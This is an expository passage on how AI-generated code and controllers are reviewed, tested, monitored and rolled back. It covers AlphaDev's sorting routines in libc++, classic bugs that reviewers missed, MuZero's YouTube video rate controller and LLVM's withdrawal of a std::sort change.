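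The merged patch avoids the problem by using the new code only when the items are ordinary numbers that take up no more space than a memory address, they lie next to each other in memory, and the comparison rule is a plain "less than" or "greater than". All other sorts still use the old code. When Dionne (2022), the lead maintainer of libc++, accepted the patch on 6 April, he called it a "no-brainer" because it had become more conservative.

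### Gaps in the library's own tests

A comparison rule can carry data, so copying the rule on every call wastes time. O'Dwyer suspected that the patch made such copies. The library had a test for this fault, but the test hadn't failed, and on 10 February O'Dwyer asked Gelmi to find out why. The merged patch suggests that the test never ran the new code, because the test sorted only pointers (memory addresses) and the new code handled only numbers. Gelmi extended the test to integers and to lists of three, four and five items.

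In a comment that Gelmi answered on 31 March, Louis Dionne pointed out a larger gap, saying that the library's tests of std::sort seemed to be lacking quite a bit. The main tests sorted plain arrays of integers, which would now go through the new code. The old code would be tested far less than before, although it would still handle everything else. Gelmi therefore added tests with pairs of integers, and with a container that stores its items in separate blocks of memory.

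The patch also fixed a gap in the tests that was unrelated to AlphaDev. The main tests already ran std::sort on every order pattern of up to eight items, including ties. For five items, these are the same 541 patterns that are enough to prove an AlphaDev routine correct. But the tests checked only that the output was in order, not that it still contained the original items, so a function that replaced every list with a row of 2s would have passed.

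AlphaDev's shortcut can cause this kind of fault if a programmer uses it in the wrong place. The second building block is meant for inputs whose last two values are already in order. If it receives 2, 2, 1, it returns 2, 2, 2, which is sorted but has lost the 1. Gelmi added a check that the output contains the same items as the input, which catches such a loss.

With that check in place, the tests cover the small routines completely for integers, so they are a stronger guarantee than anyone's reading of the code. It is unclear whether any of the three reviewers worked through the shortcut by hand, but this matters less than it would for a program that nobody can test in full.

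The patch grew from about 8 kilobytes and one file on 24 January to about 36 kilobytes and four files in April, largely because of the tests. On 23 March, after a reminder from Gelmi, Dionne wrote that he was still making sure he understood all the implications, because std::sort is so important. Klauser added the patch to the library on 8 April. None of the comments described here concerned how the agent had been trained. The reviewers didn't need to know this, because they could read, run and time the code like any other code.

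### What happened to the routines afterwards

In August 2024, the code change *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) kept AlphaDev's routines but merged them with the old ones under common names, so that the compiler would pick the right version. It also replaced the library's own list of simple comparison rules with a more general mechanism.

Three weeks later, Di Bella (2024) reported that sorting collections of about 300 items or fewer had become roughly 20 percent slower. Klauser preferred to repair the code rather than withdraw it, since the results were still correct. Kornienko (2024) then reported that the slowdown ranged from 5 to 25 percent depending on the platform, while collections of more than 5,000 items were sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast. That gain was irrelevant to him because his production code used smaller collections. Another user, eaeltsin (2024),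 wrote that the uncertainty was blocking internal releases.

On 20 September Dionne withdrew the change, after suggesting that Klauser split it into smaller parts to find the cause. On 30 October Klauser (2024), in *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, put it back. His reason was that the change also repaired an earlier slowdown on large collections, so it was worth having overall. (This episode is separate from the withdrawal of a wider change to std::sort from LLVM 16.)

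In 2022, O'Dwyer was willing to trade speed on tiny lists for speed on large ones. Kornienko's complaint was about somewhat larger collections, but it shows that any such trade is difficult because a reviewer doesn't know which sizes matter to users. Klauser couldn't have learned this by reading the code either, and needed measurements from people who ran it in production.

The routines were very probably still in libc++ in 2026. A May 2026 copy of the sorting code on codebrowser.dev, a site for reading source code, still contains the switch that selects them.

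AlphaDev also worked on a hash function, which turns a piece of data, such as a name, into a number that tells a program where to store it. In 2023 DeepMind announced that AlphaDev's version was 30 percent faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and was now part of Abseil, Google's open-source collection of C++ code. Google's engineers develop Abseil internally and then publish the results, so outsiders can't follow the review as they can for libc++.

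A hash function is also harder to check than a sort, because no single number is correct for a given name. A good function spreads its outputs evenly, so that different names rarely land in the same place, and engineers can only estimate this from many samples. According to a comment in Abseil's source code, the engineers used a standard set of statistical tests for hash functions and chose a candidate that also did well in timings of small and large programs.

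The function appears to have been short-lived, since Abseil versions from 2025 seem to handle inputs of this length with a simpler formula. Such a replacement is easy because Abseil has never guaranteed that a name will produce the same number from one run of a program to the next.

### Two faults that readers missed for years

Libraries contain plenty of human-written code that many experts have read. Two famous faults show what such readers can overlook.

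The first is in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. To find the middle of the range from position `low` to `high`, programmers usually wrote `(low + high) / 2`. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, explained in *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* why this line is wrong.

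A standard integer in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a search has narrowed a very long list to the positions from 1,000,000,000 (`low`) to 1,499,999,999 (`high`), adding them to find the middle should give 2,499,999,999, but that is too large and wraps around to −1,794,967,297. Halving this gives position −897,483,648, and the program crashes. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` instead fixes the bug because the calculation never goes above `high`.

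Bloch reported that the fault had been in Java for about nine years before it broke someone's program. He had followed a version in Jon Bentley's well-known textbook *Programming Pearls*, where the fault had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bentley had proved the method correct, but his proof assumed integers of unlimited size. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion items or more, which hardly anyone had in the 1980s.

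The second fault is in TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002 and Java later adopted. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged in a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. Each length is supposed to be greater than the sum of the two above it. Under this rule, the lengths grow quickly towards the bottom of the stack, so a small stack is enough even for a huge list, and Java's version reserved a fixed amount of space for it.

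Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, which obey the rule, and a run of 30 arrives. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges 25 and 20 into 45, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks the end of the stack and stops because 80 is greater than 45 + 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, and the program doesn't check that far back, so the rule stays broken and the stack can need more space than Java had reserved.

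Stijn de Gouw and colleagues discovered this in 2015, in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, when they tried and failed to prove the Java code correct with a verification program. They then built a list of 67,108,864 items that crashed the code. They proposed a repair that checks further back, but Java's maintainers reserved more space instead. In 2018 Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed, in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, that the new amount was still too small, so experts who had read the code with the fault in mind had still not fully repaired it.

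Neither fault could occur in AlphaDev's routines for three to five items, which don't calculate positions or keep a stack. The examples are more relevant to search agents' longer programs, or to those that do arithmetic, such as AlphaDev's decoder for Google's data format. Readers and testers of such programs can easily overlook the same cases, as everyone did when they were thinking of lists much shorter than a billion items.

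### How many defects does review find?

Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004) collects software industry estimates of the share of defects that reviewers find. Informal code review typically found about 25 percent. Formal inspection, in which several people prepare separately and then go through the code in a meeting, found about 60 percent. These are rough averages from older projects, and few teams now hold formal inspections.

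For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security faults. No one found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. More experienced developers weren't reliably better.

Suppose each reviewer finds a third of the faults, and each fault has the same chance of being found. If three reviewers worked independently, all three would miss a given fault with a probability of

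$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{8}{27} \approx 30\%.$$

This figure is probably optimistic, because reviewers tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. Security faults are also hard to find, so the figure shouldn't be applied directly to a sorting routine.

Much of what reviewers write isn't about defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013) found that developers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only about 14 percent of the review comments in the study concerned defects. More comments suggested ways to make the code tidier or easier to understand. The review of D118029 had a similar mix. Dionne's last comments were mostly about naming and style, and the most valuable objections concerned the surrounding tests, where someone who knew the library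 could spot problems an outsider would miss.

### Would the same gate work for thousands of patches?

The review of D118029 took ten weeks. The patch sat waiting for much of that time, and Gelmi had to remind the reviewers about it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reported that a typical developer at Google reviewed about four changes a week, and that half of all changes affected about 24 lines or fewer. At four changes a week, each of the three reviewers of D118029 would need 250 weeks, or nearly five years, to read a thousand patches.

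A search agent could easily produce that many proposals. Review scales well when a short program can check each one, as with AlphaTensor's thousands of 4×4 schemes, which nobody has to read. It is harder to scale for the questions Dionne and O'Dwyer asked, such as whether the tests run the new code and whether a gain in one case causes a loss in another.

Some of that human effort is reusable, though. The check that a sorted list still contains its original items needed a programmer's attention once, and it now runs on later changes to std::sort, whether a person or a machine wrote them. A project that expects many machine-written patches could have its reviewers spend more time on such tests and less on reading individual patches.

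Language models that write code have made reviewers' capacity a practical concern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) states the worry in its title, but some of its findings count against it. The merge rate (the share of proposed changes that a project accepts) and the revert rate (the share of accepted changes that it later withdraws) both stayed flat. The merge rate would probably have risen if overworked reviewers had begun to approve everything, as would the revert rate if they were letting in many more bad changes, at least for faults that users notice quickly.

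The flat revert rate is evidence that review had not broken down, but it can still mean more faults in total. A project that reverts 2 percent of its changes reverts 20 out of 1,000 and 60 out of 3,000. The rate also includes only the faults found so far. Klauser's simplification would have been included within a month, but Bloch's binary search would have been counted as a success for nine years.

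## How does MuZero choose compression settings for YouTube videos?

MuZero's rate controller picks about 150 quantization parameters (QPs) for a five-second clip, far too many to review the way AlphaDev's patch was reviewed. Engineers instead have to test the controller as a whole and correct it when they find a type of video it handles badly.

### Two passes and a fixed budget

A video encoder saves space by predicting each block of a frame from material it has already encoded and storing only the difference between the prediction and the real picture. VP9 turns that difference into numbers called coefficients, divides each by a step size and rounds the result. The QP determines the step size.

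Suppose one coefficient is 37. With a step of 4, the encoder stores 9, and the viewer's device multiplies it back to 36, an error of 1. With a step of 25, the encoder stores 1 and the device gets 25, an error of 12. At the larger step, the encoder also rounds a smaller coefficient, such as 9, to 0 because 9 ÷ 25 is only 0.36, and it can store zeros in very little space.

Mandhane and colleagues worked with libvpx, a widely used open-source VP9 encoder, in its two-pass mode. In the first pass, libvpx divides every frame into blocks of 16×16 pixels, makes a quick prediction of each block, and records how large the errors are, how much the picture moves and how noisy it is. In the second pass, it decides where to put key frames, which serve as references for other frames, and adds some reference frames that viewers never see. It then encodes the frames one by one, and the rate controller supplies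 a QP for each.

The controller's task is to get the best picture that fits a bit budget:

$$\max_{\text{QPs}}\ \text{quality of the encoded video}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{bitrate}\le\text{target}$$

The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the encoded pixels with the originals:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared error per pixel, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. An MSE of 65 gives about 30 decibels (dB), and halving the MSE adds 3 dB.

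At a target of 512 kilobits per second, a five-second clip can use 2,560 kilobits, or about 17 per frame. Dividing them equally among the frames would usually be a poor choice. Mandhane and colleagues give the example of a video that starts with a person talking and ends with sports highlights. If the encoder uses too many bits on the talking, the sports will look bad. The best division also depends on which frames are reference frames, because extra bits used on a reference frame also improve the frames that the encoder predicts from it.

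A 150-frame clip has $256^{150}$ possible sequences of QPs, far too many to try. libvpx's standard controller chooses QPs using hand-written rules. In *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, an earlier project by DeepMind and Google, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020) measured how much those choices could be improved. For each of 1,600 videos, they ran a search that varied the QPs and moved towards sequences with better results. The sequences it found needed 13 percent fewer bits on average for the same PSNR. This search is impractical for everyday use because it has to encode each video many times, but a network that learned to pick similar QPs straight away could get some of the benefit.

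The need for two passes is why the method suits uploaded videos and not live broadcasts. Google's *VP9 Bitrate Modes in Detail* likewise recommends variable bitrate, the mode that Mandhane and colleagues studied, for video on demand with a lot of motion, and constant bitrate for live streaming. (There is a partial exception. Google's *Live encoding with VP9 using FFmpeg* mentions variable bitrate as an option when a service encodes live video in chunks, and a service that accepted a few seconds' delay could in principle make two passes over each chunk.)

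### What the controller receives and how it trains

Before each frame, the network receives the following information:

- the first-pass statistics for every frame in the clip, including those still to come;
- the PSNR, the bits used and the QP for each frame already encoded;
- the position and type of the next frame;
- the length of the clip, the target bitrate and the share of the budget already spent.

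The network receives figures for motion and prediction error but not the picture itself, so it can't distinguish a face from a wall with the same statistics. Mao and colleagues, whose first-pass statistics Mandhane and colleagues reused, point out that libvpx's standard controller works from the same observations as their own network. A learned controller's advantage therefore has to come from using those observations better.

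In return, the controller gives the encoder the QP of the next frame, a whole number from 0 to 255. libvpx still does everything else, including placing key frames and predicting each block.

Mandhane and colleagues trained MuZero on 20,000 randomly selected clips, each three to seven seconds long and in 480p, a fairly low resolution. The target bitrate was 256, 384, 512, 640 or 768 kilobits per second. MuZero ran 200 simulations of its tree search to choose each QP. The policy then learned to match the search's choices, as it does in chess.

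The simulations use MuZero's learned model instead of the real encoder, which saves a lot of time. According to Mao and colleagues, encoding one frame takes at least a few hundred milliseconds. If each of the 200 simulations encoded just one real frame in 0.2 seconds, choosing a single QP would take 40 seconds, and a 150-frame clip would take 100 minutes. To make the learned model accurate enough, the researchers found it crucial to also train the network to predict the PSNR and size of the last encoded frame, and the final PSNR and bitrate of the whole clip.

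Training took 15 hours on Google's specialised chips, used 3,000 ordinary processor cores to run libvpx, and produced 400 million encoded frames. If a typical clip has 150 frames, that is roughly 27 attempts at each combination of the 20,000 clips and five targets.

### A score based on past attempts

A simple way to score an encoding is to take its PSNR and subtract a penalty for going over the target. Mao and colleagues defined the reward like this:

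$$\text{PSNR} - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \text{bitrate}-\text{target})$$

The weight of the penalty, $\lambda$, is hard to choose. If it is too low, the agent exceeds the bit budget to improve quality, and if it is too high, the agent leaves much of the budget unused. The right value depends on the clip and the target.

Mandhane and colleagues tried a standard method that adjusts the weight during training. At equal PSNR, the resulting controller needed 256 percent more bits than libvpx's standard one. It exceeded the target by more than 5 percent in a quarter of cases and landed within 5 percent of it in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

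So they replaced the penalty with a comparison. For every combination of clip and target, the training program keeps a running average of the PSNR and of the overshoot (the bitrate minus the target) from earlier attempts. A new attempt gets +1 if it beats that record and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers call this self-competition. With $P$ and $O$ for the new PSNR and overshoot, and $\bar P$ and $\bar O$ for the past averages, the score is

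$$\operatorname{sgn}(P-\bar P)\cdot\mathbb{1}[O\le 0,\ \bar O\le 0]\;-\;\operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(O,0)-\max(\bar O,0)\big)$$

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The term $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if both the new attempt and the past average meet the target, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and past attempts averaged 36.0 dB at 505, so that they met it.

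1. A new attempt reaches 36.4 dB at 510. It also meets the target, so the first term compares quality and gives +1. The second term is 0, because neither side has gone over. The score is **+1**.
2. Another attempt reaches 37.0 dB, a clearly better picture, but at 520. It breaks a target that past attempts met. The first term is now 0, and the second compares an overshoot of 8 with one of 0. The score is **−1**.

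If past attempts had instead averaged 20 over the target, the attempt at 520 would have earned +1 regardless of picture quality, because it reduced the overshoot. Quality counts only when both the past average and the new attempt are at or under the target.

The agent's score uses the same scale for every clip. A clip full of fast motion might never get above 32 dB at its target, and a still scene might easily reach 45 dB, but in both cases the agent wins by doing better than before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the score as a penalty method with a fixed weight of one, applied to comparisons with past averages, and notes that this removes the need to tune separately for each video.

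The record starts at 30 dB with no overshoot. In the published pseudocode, each new result then gets 90 percent of the weight in the average, so the agent mostly competes with its latest attempt. However, the program has to encode every clip several times at every target before the record is a useful baseline. Mandhane and colleagues warn that the method might not scale well to very large sets of training videos.

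They also tested a variant called Augmented MuZero-RC, which replaces PSNR in the comparison with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. The overshoot is negative when the bitrate is below the target, so an encoding with the same PSNR that uses 40 fewer kilobits per second counts as 0.2 dB better. This rewards the agent for saving bits when it can't improve the picture.

### Choosing a QP without search

Tree search guided the choice of every QP in training. To save time, the evaluation skipped the search and used the network's most probable QP for each frame. Searching would have taken 30,000 simulations for a 150-frame clip. Search therefore affected all of this controller's test results only through what the network had learned from it in training.

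That guess can still take later frames into account, because the first-pass statistics cover the whole clip. In one test clip with a scene change near the end, the standard controller had used up its bit budget by then and encoded the last few frames badly, whereas MuZero's had saved bits over the first 140 frames and kept the ending at a reasonable quality. In another clip, MuZero's controller encoded the first 60 frames at lower quality to improve the more complex ones after them.

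Engineers normally give the most bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. Chenjie Gu of DeepMind, who worked on the project, told Fortune that MuZero often gave many bits to only one of the two, because for many videos the other then needed few (Kahn, 2022, *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*).

The researchers left out the search and report no results with it, so it is unclear how much quality they gave up. MuZero's earlier results in games suggest different answers, because it played Atari well with little search but needed search in Go.

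Always taking the most probable quantization parameter (QP) makes faults easier to reproduce. The same network should make the same choices again when given the same clip and target, so an engineer who receives a complaint about a video can recreate the fault. This is harder with the controller that Mao and colleagues built in 2020, which drew its QP at random from the 15 most probable ones.

### Results on 3,062 clips

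For the test, Mandhane and colleagues used videos from a public YouTube dataset for compression research. They resized the videos to 480p and cut them into 3,062 five-second clips. Each controller encoded every clip at nine target bitrates between 256 and 768 kilobits per second, for a total of 27,558 encodings per controller.

For each clip, the researchers drew a curve of quality against bitrate for each controller and measured the average gap in bitrate between the curves at equal quality. Comparing the controllers at a single target would be misleading, because one might use fewer bits but also deliver a worse picture. If the standard controller needs 500 kilobits per second to reach 38 dB and the new one needs 470, the saving at that point is 6 percent.

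They repeated the comparison with two other quality measures. SSIM compares local structure, such as edges and contrast, and VMAF, which Netflix helped develop, is designed to predict how viewers would rate the picture.

| Measure | Standard libvpx controller | MuZero controller | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate at equal PSNR | baseline | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| Bitrate at equal SSIM | baseline | −3.68% | −5.11% |
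| Bitrate at equal VMAF | baseline | −0.53% | −1.88% |
| Cases over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Cases over by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Cases within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The gains shrink as the quality measure gets closer to human judgement. This is expected, since the agent trained on PSNR, which weights an error in a dark corner the same as an equally large one on a face. If VMAF is the better guide to what people notice, the saving in this test was closer to 2 percent than to 6, even for the better version. Mandhane and colleagues report no ratings by human viewers that could test this.

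Most of the standard controller's overshoots are small. It went over the target in 64 percent of cases, but by more than 5 percent in only about 6 percent of cases. The researchers consider small violations acceptable in practice, so the drop in larger overshoots from 6.13 to about 2 percent probably matters more than the drop in all overshoots from 64 to 20 percent.

The last row also shows that the augmented version of the MuZero controller finishes close to the target less often than the original. Based on the table's figures, it finished more than 5 percent below the target in about 28 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for the original. That fits its training, which rewarded it for leaving bits unused.

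Mandhane and colleagues tested only short clips at one resolution and within a narrow range of target bitrates. They say their method extends to other resolutions and bitrates, which is plausible, but they report no results for these. Their figures also cannot be ranked against the 8.5 percent saving that Mao and colleagues reported in 2020, because that was a median on a different set of 200 videos.

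### How much of YouTube used it?

DeepMind and Kahn both put the average saving in production at 4 percent, and Kahn adds that there was no noticeable loss of quality. This is close to the 4.72 percent test result, but the two are different measurements. DeepMind doesn't say which version of the controller YouTube used, how it measured quality, or how it chose the "large, diverse set of videos" behind the average.

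The two accounts, both published on 11 February 2022, describe the coverage differently. DeepMind described it as "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". Anton Zhernov, a DeepMind researcher, told Kahn that the system was in active use on most, but not all, YouTube videos. Both statements can be true, but they give very different impressions, and neither includes a figure.

"Most of the videos" probably doesn't mean most uploads. Streaming Media's *How YouTube Encodes Videos* found in a 2021 check of 1080p videos that YouTube used an older format, H.264, for videos with fewer than 3,000 views and started to use VP9 at about 3,500. Most uploads never get that many views. Zhernov may have meant most of what people watch, or most of the videos that YouTube encodes in VP9, but it isn't clear from Kahn's article which.

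YouTube's production version probably doesn't search either, because the paper's reason for leaving out the search applies even more strongly to a service of YouTube's size, but neither DeepMind nor Kahn confirms this. There is also no public information on whether YouTube retrains the network, how the controller handles long videos, or whether it works with Argos, a chip that YouTube had recently introduced to speed up VP9 encoding.

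In the published study, MuZero only picked a QP. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that MuZero had since begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references, which saved more bits.

libvpx has an interface that would suit both versions. The file that defines it, available as Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, lets an outside program choose the QP of each frame, the grouping of frames, or both. It doesn't mention MuZero, so it is evidence only that the encoder can accept such a controller.

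There is less evidence about MuZero's use in 2026. Google DeepMind's undated web page *AlphaZero and MuZero*, still online in July 2026, says in the present tense that MuZero is helping to compress YouTube videos, but doesn't say how many or in which format.

The format matters because YouTube has largely moved on from VP9. Mediasat's *YouTube plans to switch to the AV2 video codec in early 2027* (2026) reports that AV1, a newer format, accounted for more than 90 percent of watch time on the platform in March 2026. The Japanese news site Mynavi makes a weaker claim in *次期映像コーデック「AV2」がはやくもYouTubeで使えるように* (2026), that more than 90 percent of the catalogue, weighted by watch time, was *available* in AV1. A device that can't play AV1 would still receive another format.

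A controller that handles only VP9 probably matters less than it did in 2022. DeepMind could have adapted it to AV1, since Mandhane and colleagues thought their method would work for other formats, and the AV1 encoder from AOMedia, the industry group behind the format, has a similar interface for outside controllers. But *AV1/AVM development at Google* (Chong, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes work on dedicated AV1 hardware in YouTube's data centres, which may handle rate control differently. It is unknown whether MuZero sets the compression of any AV1 video on YouTube.

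### The slideshow failure

Gu also told Kahn that the controller did very well on complex videos that were difficult for other methods but struggled with slideshows, which should have been easy. It often gave more bits to the transitions between slides, where the picture changes most, and left too few for the still slides that people look at.

After discovering the flaw, YouTube's engineers added hard-coded rules for that type of video. Kahn doesn't say when they discovered it, how many videos it had affected, or whether DeepMind also changed the training.

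A test based on PSNR could easily miss this fault, because PSNR rises for a cleaner transition just as it does for a cleaner slide. The training score had the same flaw, so more training on it might not have helped. Someone had to look at the result, or at least use a measure closer to what viewers care about.

The rules fix one known case. In a hypothetical second case, a recorded lecture that shows each page of text for minutes might have the same problem but not look enough like a slideshow to trigger the rules. The engineers would have to find each such case separately unless they also changed what the agent learns to optimise.

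### What takes the place of case-by-case review?

There is no time for a reviewer to examine each QP, but five things can partly replace that review. The public evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

| Substitute | What it does | Is it documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | compare the controller with the standard one before launch | yes, in the published study |
| Narrow action | limits the controller to one number per frame | yes for the 2022 study, but DeepMind had widened the role by 2023 |
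| The encoder's own validity | produces a proper VP9 file whatever QP the controller picks | the permitted range is documented, and the rest follows from how the encoder works |
| Hand-written exceptions | override the controller on known problem videos | yes, but only for slideshows |
| Monitoring | finds faults that appear in use | no, apart from the average saving |

Offline tests are good at measuring an average and much weaker at finding rare failures. Suppose one clip in 10,000 belongs to a type that the controller handles badly. A random sample of 3,062 clips would contain none of them with a probability of

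$$(1 - 0.0001)^{3062} \approx 74\%.$$

No sample of clips can cover every possible video, whereas AlphaDev's 13 tests cover every case of sorting three items. DeepMind identifies completely new videos after launch as a difficulty that board games don't present.

MuZero chooses only the QP for each frame, and the encoder builds the file as usual. Any QP from 0 to 255 is legal, so a bad choice can make the picture ugly or the file too large, but the video will still play. The libvpx interface also lets an outside controller return −1 to leave a frame's QP to the encoder's standard rules. An engineer could use this for exceptions, but nothing public shows that YouTube's slideshow rules work that way.

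The 2020 system also checked each QP automatically. Mao and colleagues found that their network occasionally picked a QP far from the best one, an error they called catastrophic. Such an error affected later frames too, because it used too many or too few bits and left the network in a situation that its training had hardly covered, where it tended to make more mistakes.

The researchers added two safeguards. The first restricted the controller's choice to the 15 most probable QPs. The second set upper and lower limits on how many bits the encoder should have used by each point in the video. Whenever the total moved outside those limits, a simple formula shifted the next QPs to bring it back.

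Mandhane and colleagues don't describe any equivalent of these automatic review gates for the MuZero controller. Choosing the most probable QP avoids drawing an unlikely one at random, but it doesn't help when the network's first choice is wrong. YouTube may have added its own limits for production, but neither DeepMind nor Kahn mentions any.

Monitoring is the least documented substitute, and its value would depend on what YouTube measures. The 4 percent figure shows that somebody compared bitrates in production. But if slideshows made up 1 percent of videos and each lost 3 dB of quality, the average across the platform would fall by only 0.03 dB, which nobody would notice. To catch the fault, YouTube would need separate figures for different types of video, or complaints from viewers about blurry slides.

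## How is a mistake undone once it is in use?

To undo a mistake, someone has to notice the fault, find its cause, publish a fix and get it to everyone affected. For a library such as libc++, the last step is usually the slowest, because developers have built the faulty code into programs that the library's maintainers don't control. YouTube runs its own encoders, so it could probably switch back from MuZero's controller to the standard one within hours. But videos that MuZero's controller had already compressed would keep their faults until YouTube encoded them again.

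### Why a corrected library doesn't correct existing programs

In C++, std::sort is a template, source code with blanks for the type of item and the comparison rule. When a programmer uses it to sort customers by name, the compiler fills in the blanks and puts the resulting machine code into the program, so every program that uses std::sort has its own copy. Before one change to std::sort was merged, the Chrome team estimated that it would add about 65 kilobytes to Chrome's Android package (Vaish, 2022, *Modify std::sort*). An engineer at Meta asked for time to measure the effect on Meta's apps, some of which are sensitive to an increase of even a few kilobytes.

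A fix reaches users by the same route as the fault. LLVM publishes a new version of the library, and the developers of each program install it, rebuild and test the program, and release an update, which users then have to install. A program that nobody maintains keeps the fault permanently.

Sorts of common number types may be a partial exception, because LLVM's source code includes a file that seems to compile them in advance. A program that loads libc++ as a separate file could get corrected versions of these sorts when the operating system updates libc++. AlphaDev's routines sort ordinary numbers, so a fault in them might be easier to repair than most faults in std::sort. Sorts that use a programmer's own comparison rule are always compiled into the program.

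### How LLVM withdrew a new std::sort

The best-documented reversal is of the change that Chrome and Meta measured. Nilay Vaish of Google had rewritten the part of std::sort that divides a long list into smaller pieces, which made sorting random numbers up to 50 percent faster. When Dionne approved the rewrite in December 2022, he suggested that Vaish get permission to edit the library directly, in case someone had to withdraw the rewrite.

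The problem turned out to be the comparison rules that programmers supply. Under a valid rule, no item comes before itself, and if *a* comes before *b*, then *b* can't come before *a*. The full requirement, called a strict weak order, also covers chains of three items and ties. A common mistake is to write "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

Suppose a program sorts tickets by price, and one step moves a £5 ticket left while its price is less than its neighbour's. The ticket stops when it reaches another £5 ticket. If the test were "less than or equal to", the ticket would keep moving. If every ticket to its left also cost £5, the program would then go past the start of the list and compare the ticket with whatever is in that part of memory. This out-of-bounds access can crash the program, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it.

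Checking at every step whether the loop has reached the start of the list takes time. With a valid rule, the check is unnecessary wherever earlier steps have already put a small enough item on the left. Vaish's version skipped the check in more situations than the old one did.

Vaish added the change to LLVM's development version on 22 December 2022, according to his commit message. Dionne asked to disable part of it 88 days later, on 20 March 2023. In *Revert the bitset sort optimization*, Dionne (2023) explains that he and his colleagues had noticed problems after adopting a version of libc++ that contained the change, and had removed the change from their own copy. By then it had also reached the public in LLVM 16.0.0, whose release Bradbury (2023) announced in *LLVM Weekly* on 20 March.

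A rollback is useful partly because it doesn't have to wait for a complete diagnosis. Dionne first suspected a single function, an insertion sort without the boundary check, and proposed disabling it. A little over two hours later, he reported that this hadn't solved the problem. Only removing Vaish's whole change worked reliably, and Dionne still had no small example that reproduced the fault. He proposed the full withdrawal on 27 March, and the project accepted it two days later.

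The corrected code went into the release branch on 3 April, and Larabel (2023), in *LLVM 16.0.1 Released With Many Compiler Fixes*, reported the new version on 5 April. This was quick, but when LLVM announced version 16 it had already planned a bug-fix release for 4 April and another every two weeks after that. Davis (2023), in *devel/llvm16*, updated the FreeBSD package on 5 April, and Puchert (2023) updated openSUSE's a day later. These packages give developers the compiler and its tools, but the dates don't show when anyone used them to rebuild a program.

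The withdrawal was also unusually easy to arrange. Dionne was both an affected user and the library's lead maintainer, so he didn't have to persuade a stranger that the fault was real.

Danila Kutenin, a Google engineer who had worked on the new sort, pointed out that the old version had the same weakness and could crash on a list of 31 items if the rule always answered "yes". He thought the rollback probably just hid the problem for people who sorted shorter lists. Dionne accepted that the old std::sort was "slightly broken", but programs with invalid rules seemed to work with it, and he didn't want a routine update to break them without warning. Both were right, since the rollback returned users to a risk they had lived with for years but gave the project time to make that risk easier to detect.

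Google's testing may have been a poor guide to how common the problem was. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) describes how Google's engineers spent about a year preparing their code for a new sort and found several hundred bugs, including invalid comparison rules. By the time the change reached everyone else, Google's programs probably had far fewer of these bugs than most.

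### AlphaDev's routines stayed in the library

Both changes to std::sort came from Google and were in LLVM 16, so they are easy to confuse. AlphaDev's routines had entered the library eight months earlier in patch D118029, which Kutenin describes separately from the new way of dividing lists. Dionne's withdrawal commit removes Vaish's code for dividing lists and the insertion sort without boundary checks. It keeps the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers, including the building block that contains AlphaDev's swap move, and the restored code calls these routines.

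None of the engineers blamed AlphaDev's routines for the fault. The routines couldn't have caused it in the same way, because they work only on the three to five positions they are given and have no loop that could run past the end of a list. They also don't accept a programmer's own comparison rule. Comparisons can still be inconsistent if a list contains NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0 ÷ 0), because every "less than" comparison with NaN is false. The output may then be in the wrong order, but the routines stay inside the list.

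The withdrawal applied only to LLVM 16. Vaish (2023) wrote in June that his change was still in the development version and that he expected it in LLVM 17. The later source code on codebrowser.dev contains his method of dividing lists.

### How slowly fixes spread

There seem to be no published figures on how quickly developers rebuilt programs after LLVM 16.0.1. Studies of security flaws give some idea, because researchers have tracked fixes for those flaws on real computers.

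*The Attack of the Clones* (Antonio Nappa and colleagues, 2015) tracked 1,593 security faults in ten popular applications, including browsers and document readers, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. When an exploit for a fault became available, the median share of vulnerable computers with the fix was at most 14 percent.

Eighty of those faults were in code shared by two applications, the closest parallel to a library. The fixes for the two applications came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. Even then, many computers received the fix for one application and kept the fault in the other. The data are old, and applications with automatic updates did better, so a modern browser probably gets fixes much faster.

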